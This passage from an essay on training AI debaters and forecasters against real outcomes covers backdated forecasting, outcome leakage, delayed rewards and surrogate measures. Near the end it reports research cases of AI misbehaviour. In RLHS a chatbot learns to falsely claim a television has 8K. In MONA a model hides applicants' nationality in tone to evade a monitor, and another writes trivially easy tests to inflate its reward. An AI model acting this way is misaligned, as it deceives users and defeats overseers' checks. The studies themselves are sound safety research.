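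Hossain and colleagues reply that the operator can ignore the lottery and count the answers, since traders will have submitted nearly all their evidence. This is a good reply if the operator wants the test questions, but it helps less if someone wants a forecast, because the market price then predicts a lottery that is close to a coin toss.

Settling by evidence still has an advantage over settling by belief, because anyone can rerun a test question and see which model gets it right. Hubinger's protocol settles by belief, as does *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* (2023), which uses the last trader's forecast in place of the outcome. Arguments about the drug are harder to settle by counting evidence. The settlement rule gives every item the same weight, so ten weak reports of success would outweigh one careful report of failure.

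Forged evidence does more damage here than in a market settled by an event, because it can change the winner. Hossain and colleagues would have an AI judge accept or reject each submission. A trader who thinks the judge is wrong could stake money on a challenge and write a counter-argument. She would get the money back with a small reward if the judge changed its decision, and lose it otherwise. They rejected letting traders vote on one another's evidence, because traders with money on one side would approve whatever helped that side. The challenger still has to persuade the same AI judge, and the researchers acknowledge that the whole market depends on that judge. They have not yet run such a market to see how often the judge would accept forgeries.

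## Training on outcomes that are already on record

An evidence market avoids waiting for an event by settling without one. A developer can also avoid the wait by asking a model about events that happened after its knowledge cutoff. The outcomes aren't in the model's training data, but the developer can look them up. If the training data ends in March and the drug trial's results come out in November, a developer who trains the model in December can ask for a forecast and score it immediately.

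Researchers have trained single forecasting models on thousands of these backdated questions, and the models' forecasts improved. The hard part is keeping the outcomes out of everything the model reads, including the questions.

### From a news report to a reward

The training usually has five steps:

1. The developer collects questions that resolved after the cutoff, either from betting sites or by having a language model write them from news reports.
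2. For each question, the developer picks a forecast date and gives the model only sources published before it.
3. The model writes several separate forecasts, each with its own reasoning.
4. A program scores each forecast against the recorded outcome.
5. Training makes the reasoning behind the better forecasts more likely and the rest less likely.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, automated the first step. They had a language model write three questions from each of 248,321 news articles. A typical question asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025, and names the parliament's announcement as the source that settles it. A second model discarded questions that the article didn't clearly answer, picked the best of the rest and rewrote any that gave the answer away. Before rewriting, more than 40% of the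 questions it picked contained the answer word for word. Of about 745,000 questions, 52,183 remained after all the filtering.

Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting. *Curating the Future*, the 2026 version of the paper, attributes this to shortcuts that the model learned from flawed questions. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions worked better than training on 30,000 questions from which the researchers had removed only the leaked answers.

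The last step compares forecasts of the same event. Suppose the model makes four forecasts, putting the probability that the drug will fail at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the drug does fail. The Brier rewards are −0.64, −0.36, −0.16 and −0.04, with an average of −0.30. Training then makes the first two forecasts less likely and the last two more likely, in proportion to how far each reward is from the average.

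The standard version of this method, group relative policy optimisation, also divides each distance by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, found that this made their model overconfident. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the model gives one forecast of 90% and one of 100%. If the event happens, the 100% forecast scores better by 0.01. If it doesn't, the 100% forecast scores worse by 0.19, so the 90% forecast does better on average. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two gaps the same size, so the 100% forecast does better on average because it scores better nine times out of ten.

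With the division, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%. Without it, only 7.9% were, but the model sometimes switched to Chinese or wrote gibberish in the middle of its reasoning. The researchers added penalties for both, and for giving no explanation.

### Three trained forecasters

The table gives the data and tests for three models. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained the first mainly to forecast Polymarket questions. The second is OpenForecaster, by Chandak and colleagues, and the third is from *Future-as-Label*, by Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026).

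| | Polymarket model | Future-as-Label | OpenForecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 14 billion parameters | 32 billion | 8 billion |
| Training questions | 10,000 from Polymarket and 100,000 generated | 5,120 generated from news | 52,183 generated from news and about 2,000 from Metaculus |
| Reward | Brier | Logarithmic | Brier, plus one point for a correct answer to an open-ended question |
| Test questions | 1,265 from Polymarket | 500 generated and 293 from Metaculus | 302 generated from news |
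| Test period | After the last training question resolved; examples date from February 2025 | From February 2025 | May to August 2025 |

Training lowered the Polymarket model's average Brier penalty from 0.215 to 0.190. OpenAI's much larger model o1 scored 0.202, and the market's prices scored 0.151. The 0.190 combines seven forecasts for each question, so some of the improvement may come from combining them. A version trained with a different algorithm scored 0.192, which was not significantly better than o1's score.

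Turtel, Franklin and colleagues also simulated buying one share on every question at a cent above the market price. The trained model made $52 on bets that cost $433, and o1 made $39. Nearly all the trained model's profit came from questions priced near even odds, between 40 and 60 cents. It had no detectable advantage when prices were closer to zero or a dollar. So the model's forecasts added some information to the market's, even though they were less accurate overall.

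On the Metaculus questions, Future-as-Label reduced the Brier penalty from 0.247 to 0.179. An untrained model from the same family with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211. The calibration error, which is the average gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happened, fell from 0.22 to 0.10. Before training, however, the smaller model's Brier penalty was hardly better than that of a constant 50% forecast, and its logarithmic score was slightly worse, so much of the gain may have come from reducing overconfidence rather than from predicting events better.

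OpenForecaster answers open-ended questions, so it has to think of the possible outcomes itself. It gives one answer and a probability $q$ that the answer is right. Its Brier reward is

$$2q - q^2 \text{ if the answer is right,} \qquad -q^2 \text{ if it is wrong}$$

When Chandak and colleagues trained on this reward alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. An unlikely answer earns little even when correct, only about 0.10 at a stated probability of 5%. Adding a point for each correct answer cut these "Unknown" answers to about 4%. The extra point doesn't depend on $q$, so the model still scores best by stating its real confidence in whatever answer it gives. Rewarding correct answers alone made the model so overconfident that it scored worse than if it had always stated a probability of zero.

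On the test questions, OpenForecaster had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, an open model 15 times its size, although several larger models gave more correct answers. Chandak and colleagues also report that the model's forecasts about events up to 2028 became more consistent with one another, but their figures conflict. The main text gives improvements of 44% and 19% on two measures, while the detailed results give 15% and 4%. The detailed results also show that the probabilities it gave for an event and for its opposite became less consistent after training. That would be a serious fault in a model that has to argue both sides of a question.

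The most interesting result for debate is that training also made OpenForecaster's stated confidence match its accuracy better on tasks without any forecasting: SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) and MMLU-Pro (exam questions from many subjects). A model can apparently learn something general from resolved events about when to be sure. A debater trained this way might therefore be more honest about its confidence on questions that no archive covers. But all three benchmarks have answer keys, and the model had no opponent to beat, so the result doesn't show that it would stay calibrated if it were rewarded for persuading.

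### How many outcomes it takes

Suppose one forecaster's Brier penalty is lower than another's by 0.02 on average, while the difference on a single question typically varies by 0.2. After $n$ independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is $0.2/\sqrt{n}$. For the gap to equal two standard errors,

$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 0.2}{0.02}\right)^2 = 400$$

Detecting a gap half as large, 0.01, would take 1,600 questions. The same assumptions fit the Polymarket test well. With 1,265 questions, two standard errors come to 0.011, which is the advantage over o1 that Turtel, Franklin and colleagues report as just significant. The improvement of 0.068 in Future-as-Label is large enough to show clearly with 293 questions.

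These figures require independent questions, and real ones often depend on the same event. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of a model asked in September 2024 about American politics in 2025. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election, so a model that simply assumes one winner will do very well or very badly on all of them together. If questions come in groups of $m$, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ questions are worth only

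$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.2, 400 questions are worth about 83, and the developer would need 1,920 to match 400 independent questions.

The type of question also affects how noisy training is. Chandak and colleagues point out that bad reasoning has about an even chance of reaching the right answer to a yes-or-no question, so training often reinforces it. When they tested a model on open-ended questions, training on 20,000 yes-or-no questions raised its score from −0.009 to 0.004, while training on 20,000 open-ended questions raised it to 0.086. But open-ended training alone didn't improve yes-or-no forecasts, and training on a mixture of the two worked best across both types. Most forecasts that could test a debater's position, including the one about the drug, are yes-or-no questions.

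### How outcomes leak

A model can score well on backdated questions without foresight if information about the outcome reaches it. Paleka and colleagues found several ways this happens.

The wording of a question can reveal its answer. In 2021, someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows it is answering in 2025, and that the question has resolved, can deduce that she didn't, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, had resolved early in this way. A developer can prevent this kind of leak by using only questions for which every possible answer would be known by now. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues did so for their test by keeping only questions due to close before they built it.

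Search engines also leak information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and allowed only pages from before 2020, the results were mostly about American politics, although the date had no special political meaning until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. Some pages had the wrong date, and others were old but ranked highly because of what happened later. Chandak and colleagues used a fixed monthly archive of news instead of live search, and withheld every article from the last month before a question resolved.

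A model's official cutoff date is only approximate. One version of GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and answered that it had no information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. They could not rule out a good guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit. A model's release date is a safer limit. The Qwen3 models, on which Future-as-Label and OpenForecaster are both based, have no official cutoff, so Chandak and colleagues tested only on events after their release in April 2025. Future-as-Label's test period starts in February 2025, and Qwen3's training data may cover some of the early events. Qwen3 would have had the same information before the Future-as-Label training, so this probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, but that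 training could have made the model better at using partly memorized information.

Even without a leak, questions written from news reports are a biased sample, because newspapers report what happened far more often than what didn't. One dataset asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked this beforehand, and the detail suggests the answer is yes. Simple classifiers used such clues to answer more than 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly.

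Researchers usually check for leaks by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this check doesn't work. They scored five leading models only on events after each model's cutoff, so none could have memorised an outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older events, the pattern researchers take as evidence of a leak, because they had read more about the world as it was shortly before those events. Zhang and Stadie prove that researchers can't distinguish this legitimate advantage from memorised outcomes using scores alone, however many they collect.

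A partial leak can give a model most of the benefit of knowing the outcome. Suppose a drug failed, and a model with no memory of the result would have put the chance of failure at 20%. If a faint memory moves its estimate halfway to the truth, to 60%, its Brier penalty falls from 0.64 to 0.16, which is 75% of the reduction it would get from knowing the answer. In general, moving a fraction $w$ of the way to the truth removes a fraction $w(2-w)$ of the penalty.

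Zhang and Stadie suggest two better checks. A developer can look for a sudden drop in the model's performance at its training cutoff, which points to a leak because memorised outcomes should stop there, while ordinary knowledge should fade gradually. A developer can also compare the model with an older one whose cutoff comes before all the questions. Using these checks on leading models, they found one clear sign of leakage at a cutoff. In five other models that would have looked suspicious under the usual comparison, they found no significant leak at the cutoffs they tested, although they could have missed a small one.

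Training itself can also leak answers. A model that learns from one question who won an election can use that knowledge on an earlier-dated question about the primaries. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues therefore showed the model each question once, in date order, and report that repeating questions led to severe overfitting. Chandak and colleagues trained on their questions five times, and in earlier trials saw no notable difference between date order and random order. Paleka and colleagues add that sorting by date teaches a model to forecast only a short way ahead, because it has always just learned the latest news.

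A leak would undermine debate training in particular, because a forecast loses its use-novelty if the debater already knows the result.

### Replaying old disputes

News questions rarely involve a theory, so to train debaters on disputes like the one over Uranus, a developer might use past disputes from the history of science. Their outcomes are known, including some that took decades to arrive. However, an ordinary language model has already been trained on text that reports those outcomes.

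One solution is to use a model trained only on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents such a model, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English training text from before 1931. Astronomers found Neptune long before that date, so talkie could not predict its discovery without hindsight. The model might suit the dispute over continental drift, which geologists settled decades later.

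Levine and colleagues tested how well the language model talkie anticipated later events by giving it nearly 5,000 short descriptions from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". They measured how surprising each description was to the model, in bits per byte of text. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This is only weak evidence about foresight, because talkie did not give probabilities for any event. Part of the rise could come from unfamiliar words and names, which would surprise a reader from 1930 even if he had foreseen the event. Levine and colleagues describe the test as an early attempt and plan better ones.

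Some later knowledge got into talkie despite the filters. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters could identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and name New Deal laws. The larger model can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Old texts can be misdated or contain modern introductions and footnotes, and modern software for reading scanned pages sometimes inserts modern facts. Levine and colleagues also used recent Claude models to train talkie to hold a conversation, which could introduce modern habits of thought as well as modern manners.

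The model is also weak. It does worse than an otherwise identical model trained on modern web text with the same amount of computation, and removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 closes only about half the gap. Given examples of Python code, it can write a few one-line programs. In the best reported case, it reversed a simple cipher by changing a plus sign to a minus. A debater this weak could hardly produce a good new argument about geology. Levine and colleagues planned to release a model comparable to GPT-3 in summer 2026. They estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

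The other solution is to disguise the dispute so that a modern model can't recognise it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (October 2026) tried this with an open model of 20 billion parameters. The model had to say which of two explanations reinterpreted the existing theory, as relativity reinterpreted the equations that Hendrik Lorentz had explained by an ether. The test used three historical episodes and two that the researchers had constructed, with twelve attempts at each. They changed all the names in both disguised versions, and in one they also removed the statistics on how well each explanation fitted the data.

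| Episode | Named | Disguised, with statistics | Disguised, without statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned ordinary crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two constructed episodes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All five | 87% | 48% | 53% |

Once the model could not recognise the episodes, it did no better overall than the 50% expected from guessing. Relativity was the exception, because its formula is recognisable even when the symbols are renamed. The paper concludes that the model behaved as if it were recalling the answers rather than judging the explanations.

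That conclusion is plausible for the historical episodes, but the constructed ones complicate it. The model could not have read about their outcomes in a history book, yet its accuracy on them fell even further, from 83% to 25%. Meaningful names may make a problem easier to think about, and the paper notes that renaming things also affects models' accuracy on school arithmetic. Sixty attempts at five episodes are also much weaker evidence than sixty separate episodes would be. Still, the test gives developers good reason not to train on famous disputes under their real names, since debaters could be rewarded for remembering the outcome. But disguising a dispute thoroughly enough to prevent recognition may also remove what the debaters need to argue sensibly.

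The historical record is also a biased sample. Writers retell the story of Wegener because the experts were wrong to reject continental drift, and they forget most of the theories that were rightly rejected. Debaters trained on the famous cases would learn to side with the outsider. A fair training set would need failed predictions, such as the planet Vulcan, as well as confirmed ones, such as Neptune, but few disputes of either kind are as well documented as those two.

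### From a forecaster to a debater

None of the three trained forecasters has an opponent or a judge, so their rewards depend only on the forecast. A developer could turn the same pipeline into debate training as follows:

1. Find a dispute in dated articles, along with an event that the two sides expected with different probabilities.
2. Give both debaters and the judge the same frozen set of articles from before the event.
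3. Record each debater's probability before the debate, and the judge's before and after each speech.
4. Reward the debaters for their own forecasts and for how much their speeches improved the judge's, using the recorded outcome.

The first step needs a new kind of question, because a question such as who will become prime minister has a clear answer but doesn't test any general claim. The model that writes the questions would have to find what the two sides disagreed about and check that the event bears on it, using only articles from before the event. Otherwise, it would tend to pick disputes whose results turned out to be interesting.

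The judge must also not know the outcome. This is easy to overlook because a forecaster trained alone has no judge. A person who reads the news in December already knows that the drug failed, so his verdict would not show how the arguments would have affected him in March. The developer would need people who had not heard of the event, or an AI judge whose training data predates the outcome. An older and weaker model could work, since debate is meant to help judges who know less than the debaters.

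To find out whether debate helped, the developer would have to train three copies of the same model on the same questions: one on the judge's verdicts, one on outcomes without debate, and one on outcomes with debate. If the third copy forecast no better than the second and didn't help a new judge more than the first, the debate would have added cost without any benefit. The comparison would need at least several hundred independent disputes, because the advantage might be as small as 0.02.

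Each new model leaves its developer fewer recent disputes to train on. Paleka and colleagues note that training cutoffs have moved closer to release dates, which leaves only a few months of later events. Chandak and colleagues can generate new questions as news arrives, but the forecasts can't cover a longer period than the time since the model's cutoff. An older model allows longer forecasts, but its arguments are weaker. Disputes that will take another ten years to settle have no outcome on record yet.

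## Training when the outcome is years away

The drug trial produces results after eight months, but it might take a ten-year follow-up study to show whether the drug helps patients live longer. Suppose two debaters argue about that in 2026, and one puts the chance of longer survival at 70% while the other puts it at 20%. The developer stores both forecasts and scores them in 2036. The scoring formula still works, but by then the developer can do very little with the reward.

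### What goes wrong in ten years

The wait doesn't weaken the incentive as it would for a person holding a bet, because training applies the reward whenever it arrives. But by then the model that earned the reward will be long out of use. A ten-year forecast that resolved in 2026 would have come from a system that predates the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, and nobody would now want to improve that system.

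The developer could use the old debate to train the 2036 model instead. But reinforcement learning makes a model's own successful outputs more likely, and the 2036 model would not have written the 2026 argument. Researchers call such outdated data off-policy. The standard correction multiplies the reward for a text $x$ by

$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(x)}{P_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

which is the probability that the new model would write the text, divided by the probability that the old one would. For an argument of 1,000 tokens, this is a product of 1,000 ratios. If the new model finds each token just 1% less likely, the product is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, and the old argument has almost no effect. A text that the new model happens to find slightly more likely gets an enormous weight. Developers can cap the weights to keep training stable, but then the correction is no longer accurate.

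The developer also cannot reuse the 2026 question as a backdated one, because a model with a 2035 cutoff would be making only a one-year forecast.

Questions that take years to resolve are also scarce. A developer would struggle to collect the 400 or so independent ones needed to detect a modest advantage, since one pandemic or financial crisis can determine the answers to many of them.

Finally, nobody can tell which argument earned the reward. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues applied a single final reward to every token of the model's reasoning. The events it predicted resolved within days or weeks, and luck partly averages out over thousands of questions. Over ten years, many more unrelated events can affect the outcome. Suppose the debater who gave 20% argued that the drug slowly damages the liver. By 2036, the patients who took it have not lived longer than the others, but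 only because the others switched to a better drug in 2029. The debater still gets the full reward for its argument about the liver.

### What delay costs in theory

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) works out how much reward a program loses to delay when it must keep making decisions before earlier results arrive. For instance, a website has to choose advertisements for new visitors before it knows whether the last ones clicked. The loss is measured as regret, which is the reward the program would have earned by following the best single strategy throughout, minus the reward it did earn. The regret added by delay depends mainly on $G$, the largest number of results outstanding at once.

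Suppose a developer records one forecast a day and each takes ten years to resolve, so $G$ is about 3,650. In the worst case, the outcomes follow no fixed pattern and could even come from an opponent trying to cause mistakes. Joulani and colleagues handle this case by running many copies of the learner. Each copy makes a forecast and then waits for the result, while other copies make the next forecasts. If $R(n)$ is the upper limit on regret after $n$ forecasts without delay, the limit with delay is

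$$(G+1)\,R\!\left(\frac{n}{G+1}\right)$$

In many problems $R(n)$ grows with the square root of $n$, so delay multiplies the limit by $\sqrt{G+1}$, about 60 here. After 20 years, each copy would have made only two forecasts, and it would have had only one result to learn from before making the second.

Delay costs much less if the problem is stable, meaning that every result is an independent draw from probabilities that never change. Any past result for a strategy is then as informative as any other, so one learner can use the results in whatever order they arrive. The limit becomes

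$$R(n) + \sum_i \Delta_i G_i$$

where $\Delta_i$ is how much reward strategy $i$ loses per forecast compared with the best strategy, and $G_i$ is the expected maximum number of results outstanding for it. If the developer is comparing two ways of arguing, and the worse one loses 0.1 per forecast, the delay adds at most 365 to the limit. That total stays the same even if the developer continues for a century.

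A few very slow questions do little harm in the stable case, because $G$ depends on how many results are outstanding, not on how many years they take. With one forecast a day and random waits averaging 100 days, Joulani and colleagues' formula implies that the expected maximum number of outstanding results over 10,000 forecasts is at most about 180. A developer could therefore add some ten-year questions to a large set of short ones with little harm, provided that the debater can learn the same lessons from the short ones.

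That condition is hard to meet. Doctors will run trials differently in 2036, so a way of arguing that predicted results well in 2026 may no longer do so. The learner in the theorem also chooses from a fixed list of strategies, while new language models argue in ways that older ones did not. Finally, the theorem assumes that the length of the wait is unrelated to the result, but companies have a reason to publish bad results late.

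### Milestones and surrogate measures

The most obvious remedy is to split the long forecast into forecasts that can be checked sooner. The debaters could forecast whether the drug will lower patients' cholesterol within two years, and the developer could reward them in 2028.

Suppose both debaters give this milestone 80%. The first thinks patients have an 85% chance of living longer if cholesterol falls and a 10% chance if it doesn't, which gives its overall 70%. The second thinks cholesterol makes no difference and says 20% either way. In 2028 both get the same reward. If cholesterol has fallen, their forecasts are further apart than before, at 85% and 20%. The milestone tested something they agreed on, and the link they dispute, between cholesterol and survival, remains untested until 2036. A milestone such as fewer heart attacks after five years would separate them better, but it takes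 longer to arrive.

Economists estimate that link from older data with a surrogate index, which predicts a long-term outcome from several short-term ones and is fitted to earlier cases in which both are known. Susan Athey and colleagues applied it to a job-training programme in California and found that a year and a half of employment records would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect over nine years. For the drug, a developer could use old studies that measured cholesterol, blood pressure and survival to turn the new patients' two-year results into a probability of longer life. That probability would be the proxy reward.

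The index is reliable only if the drug affects survival entirely through the short-term measures, and if the old relationship between those measures and survival still holds. The first condition failed in a well-known case from the 1980s, when doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because irregular heartbeats predicted death. A randomised trial then found that patients on two of the drugs died at more than twice the rate of those on a placebo.

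A debater that foresaw such a failure would lose reward for saying so, as would any debater that correctly argued that a new case differs from the ordinary cases the index was learned from. Suppose the index gives a 60% chance of longer life, but a debater believes the chance is 20% because this drug harms the heart in an unusual way. The Brier rule, applied against the index, gives the debater −0.40 for stating 20% and −0.24 for stating 60%.

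### Paying on a later forecast

A developer could also open a betting market on the ten-year question and score the debaters against its price after a year. If the price is $m$ and the debater stated $p$, the first payment is the score it would expect if the price were the true probability:

$$m\,S(p,1) + (1-m)\,S(p,0)$$

When the event resolves, the developer adds the difference between the actual score and this amount to the debater's reward. With a price of 50%, the debater that predicted 70% first gets −0.29 under the Brier rule. If the patients live longer, a correction of +0.20 brings its total to −0.09, the score it would have received by waiting. Temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, similarly adjusts earlier predictions towards later ones.

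If the price is right on average, the expected correction is zero, and rewarding a debater early gives it the same incentive as waiting for the outcome. Prices seem fairly good on questions that resolve soon, since Polymarket's were more accurate than the forecasting model trained on its questions. But a price can be wrong for decades. Suppose a market in 1925 had given continental drift a 5% chance. A debater that said 80% would have received a reward of −0.61, and one that agreed with the market −0.05. The correction would have come in the 1960s, after the developer had trained generations of models to agree with geologists who wrongly rejected the theory.

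A panel's later forecast may not differ from its earlier one. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months. The organisers rewarded them for sharing their best arguments, yet neither side changed the other's views much. A developer who had rewarded AI debaters for matching the panel's later forecasts would mostly have rewarded them for agreeing with whichever side was larger.

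### Checking whether forecasts fit together

A forecast for 2036 can contradict the same model's other forecasts today. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this into a score. They wrote ten rules that any set of probabilities should obey. The simplest is that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. Another covers conditional forecasts:

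$$P(A)\,P(B \mid A) = P(A \text{ and } B)$$

To measure a violation, they treat the model's probabilities as prices and calculate the profit a trader could make whatever happened. If a model gives a 70% chance that patients live longer and a 40% chance that they don't, the guaranteed profit is 0.011, where the market's stakes are 1. If it gives 99% and 11%, the total is again ten points too high, but the profit is 0.057, because the same error matters more near certainty.

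The researchers tested forecasters built on eight language models, using questions that resolved in mid-2024, after the models' training. Forecasters with fewer violations tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation was above 0.9 for some rules, including the conditional one, but other rules gave little information. The researchers also wrote 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, so that developers can compare models on long-range forecasts now.

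Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusts its answers to remove contradictions among related questions. It became more consistent on the rules they had optimised for, but not on other rules, and its forecasts became no more accurate. Consistency and accuracy probably correlate because more capable models have more of both, so making a model consistent does not give it the knowledge it lacks. The two debaters in the drug example are both perfectly consistent, so consistency checks cannot show which is right. A developer could still use the checks to find badly constructed forecasts before storing them for ten years.

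### Asking the judge again after a simulation

A developer who can't wait for the consequences could simulate them. *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does this for chatbots that give advice. In the main test, a chatbot advises a shopper who wants, say, a television with 8K resolution. In ordinary training, the shopper rates the conversation as soon as it ends, so the chatbot can earn a high rating by falsely claiming that a television has 8K. In RLHS, the evaluator gives a rating only after a second language model has simulated the purchase and shown whether the television met the requirement. Language models played the shopper and the evaluator during training.

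With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the actual value of the purchases fell below zero. The researchers then had 200 people use the finished chatbots and scored true utility as −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulation |
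|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought. This is good evidence that a judge's verdict can be a misleading training signal, and that even a simulated consequence can help.

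Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation needn't be accurate, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot gains nothing by trying to influence them. But the simulator in the shopping test could look up the television's resolution, whereas no simulator can look up whether patients will live longer in 2036. A simulator that estimates a 30% chance of this would show it happening in 30% of its runs, and a debater scored on those runs would learn to say 30%. Letting the simulator read the debate might improve its estimate, but the debaters could then try to persuade it, as they would a judge. If it doesn't read the debate, no argument can correct its estimate. Simulation seems more useful for checkable claims made during the debate, such as what an existing study found.

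### Whether a good record on short questions carries over

These remedies would matter less if short-term accuracy predicted long-term accuracy. A developer could then train a model on questions that resolve within months and rely on it for questions about 2036. The tournament that Karger and colleagues describe allowed a test of this. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part between June and October 2022, and 38 of the questions had resolved by mid-2025.

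The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that forecasters' accuracy on those questions was almost unrelated to their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The institute compared forecasters' short-term accuracy with their beliefs about 2100, because nobody yet knows which beliefs are right. The result therefore shows only that the forecasters' records gave no reason to prefer one side, not that good short-term forecasters are bad at long-term forecasts. The test was also weak. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, so any correlation between skill and beliefs would have been hard to detect. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend, partly because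 many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities.

The questions about AI did separate the groups. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
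| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts came closer every time, and Karger and colleagues report that specialists were also more pessimistic about AI in the long run. The four results support that pessimism much less than four separate successes would, because they share one premise, that AI would advance quickly. Someone can also expect fast progress without expecting disaster, as the sceptics in the institute's later collaboration on AI risk did. The experts were further off on climate technology. Their median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes, compared with the superforecasters' 0.32 million and an actual 0.01 million.

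More of the questions resolve in 2030. The institute can then check whether people who were accurate over three years were also accurate over eight, which would be a more direct test of what a developer needs to know.

### Rewarding steps instead of results

Some researchers think that developers should not reward distant results at all. *The spectrum* (2022), by Ought, a research organisation that built tools for reasoning with language models, argues for supervising the process, which means rewarding each step of the work for being sensible. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan, not because they knew the failure rate of many similar telescopes. Ought argues for treating AI in the same way because outcome data for forecasts over decades is expensive or impossible to collect, and because a capable system trained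 on outcomes will eventually find ways to make the measurement look good without making the result good.

A developer could divide the question about the drug into short tasks: finding the relevant trials, checking whether their patients resembled ordinary patients, looking for signs of liver damage, and combining the answers. A judge could assess each task the same day, so the reward would reach the model that did the work and be tied to the step that earned it.

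Ought concedes that training the whole system on its final result will almost always do better on any single measure. In image recognition and language processing, systems trained that way replaced more structured ones. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* provides some evidence on the other side. It found that a reward model trained on individual steps was much more reliable than one trained only on final answers, but says it is unknown how far this extends beyond mathematics. It may not extend to debate, because deciding how much weight a small liver study deserves is less clear-cut than checking whether a step in a proof is valid.

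Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a version of the idea at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action partly for the rewards that follow it. MONA rewards it only for

$$r^I + r^A$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer looks ahead, but actual consequences never enter the reward.

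In one experiment, a Gemini model handled invented loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. By design, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its score rose above what was possible without knowing the nationality. Under MONA, it scored about as well as cash flow allowed, and changing an applicant's nationality no longer affected its decisions.

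In another experiment, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, so it received high rewards even though its programs were bad. The model trained with MONA received lower rewards but wrote better programs.

When Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's estimate in the loan task with the actual result that a fixed copy of the model achieved by finishing the task, the method stopped working and the hidden signals returned. They expect a prediction market to have a similar weakness. Traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high score and raise the price, so the overseer would approve the trick without learning about it. This is a problem for any scheme that rewards debaters based on a later price, if the debaters can influence what the traders are predicting.

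This objection is weaker for a sealed forecast. The loan model could cheat because its first step affected its second, but a debater whose forecast stays secret until 2036 can do little to change how long patients live. The objection becomes strong again if people act on the forecasts, or if the reward depends on something a debater can affect, such as a judge's later opinion.

### The judge's mistakes come back

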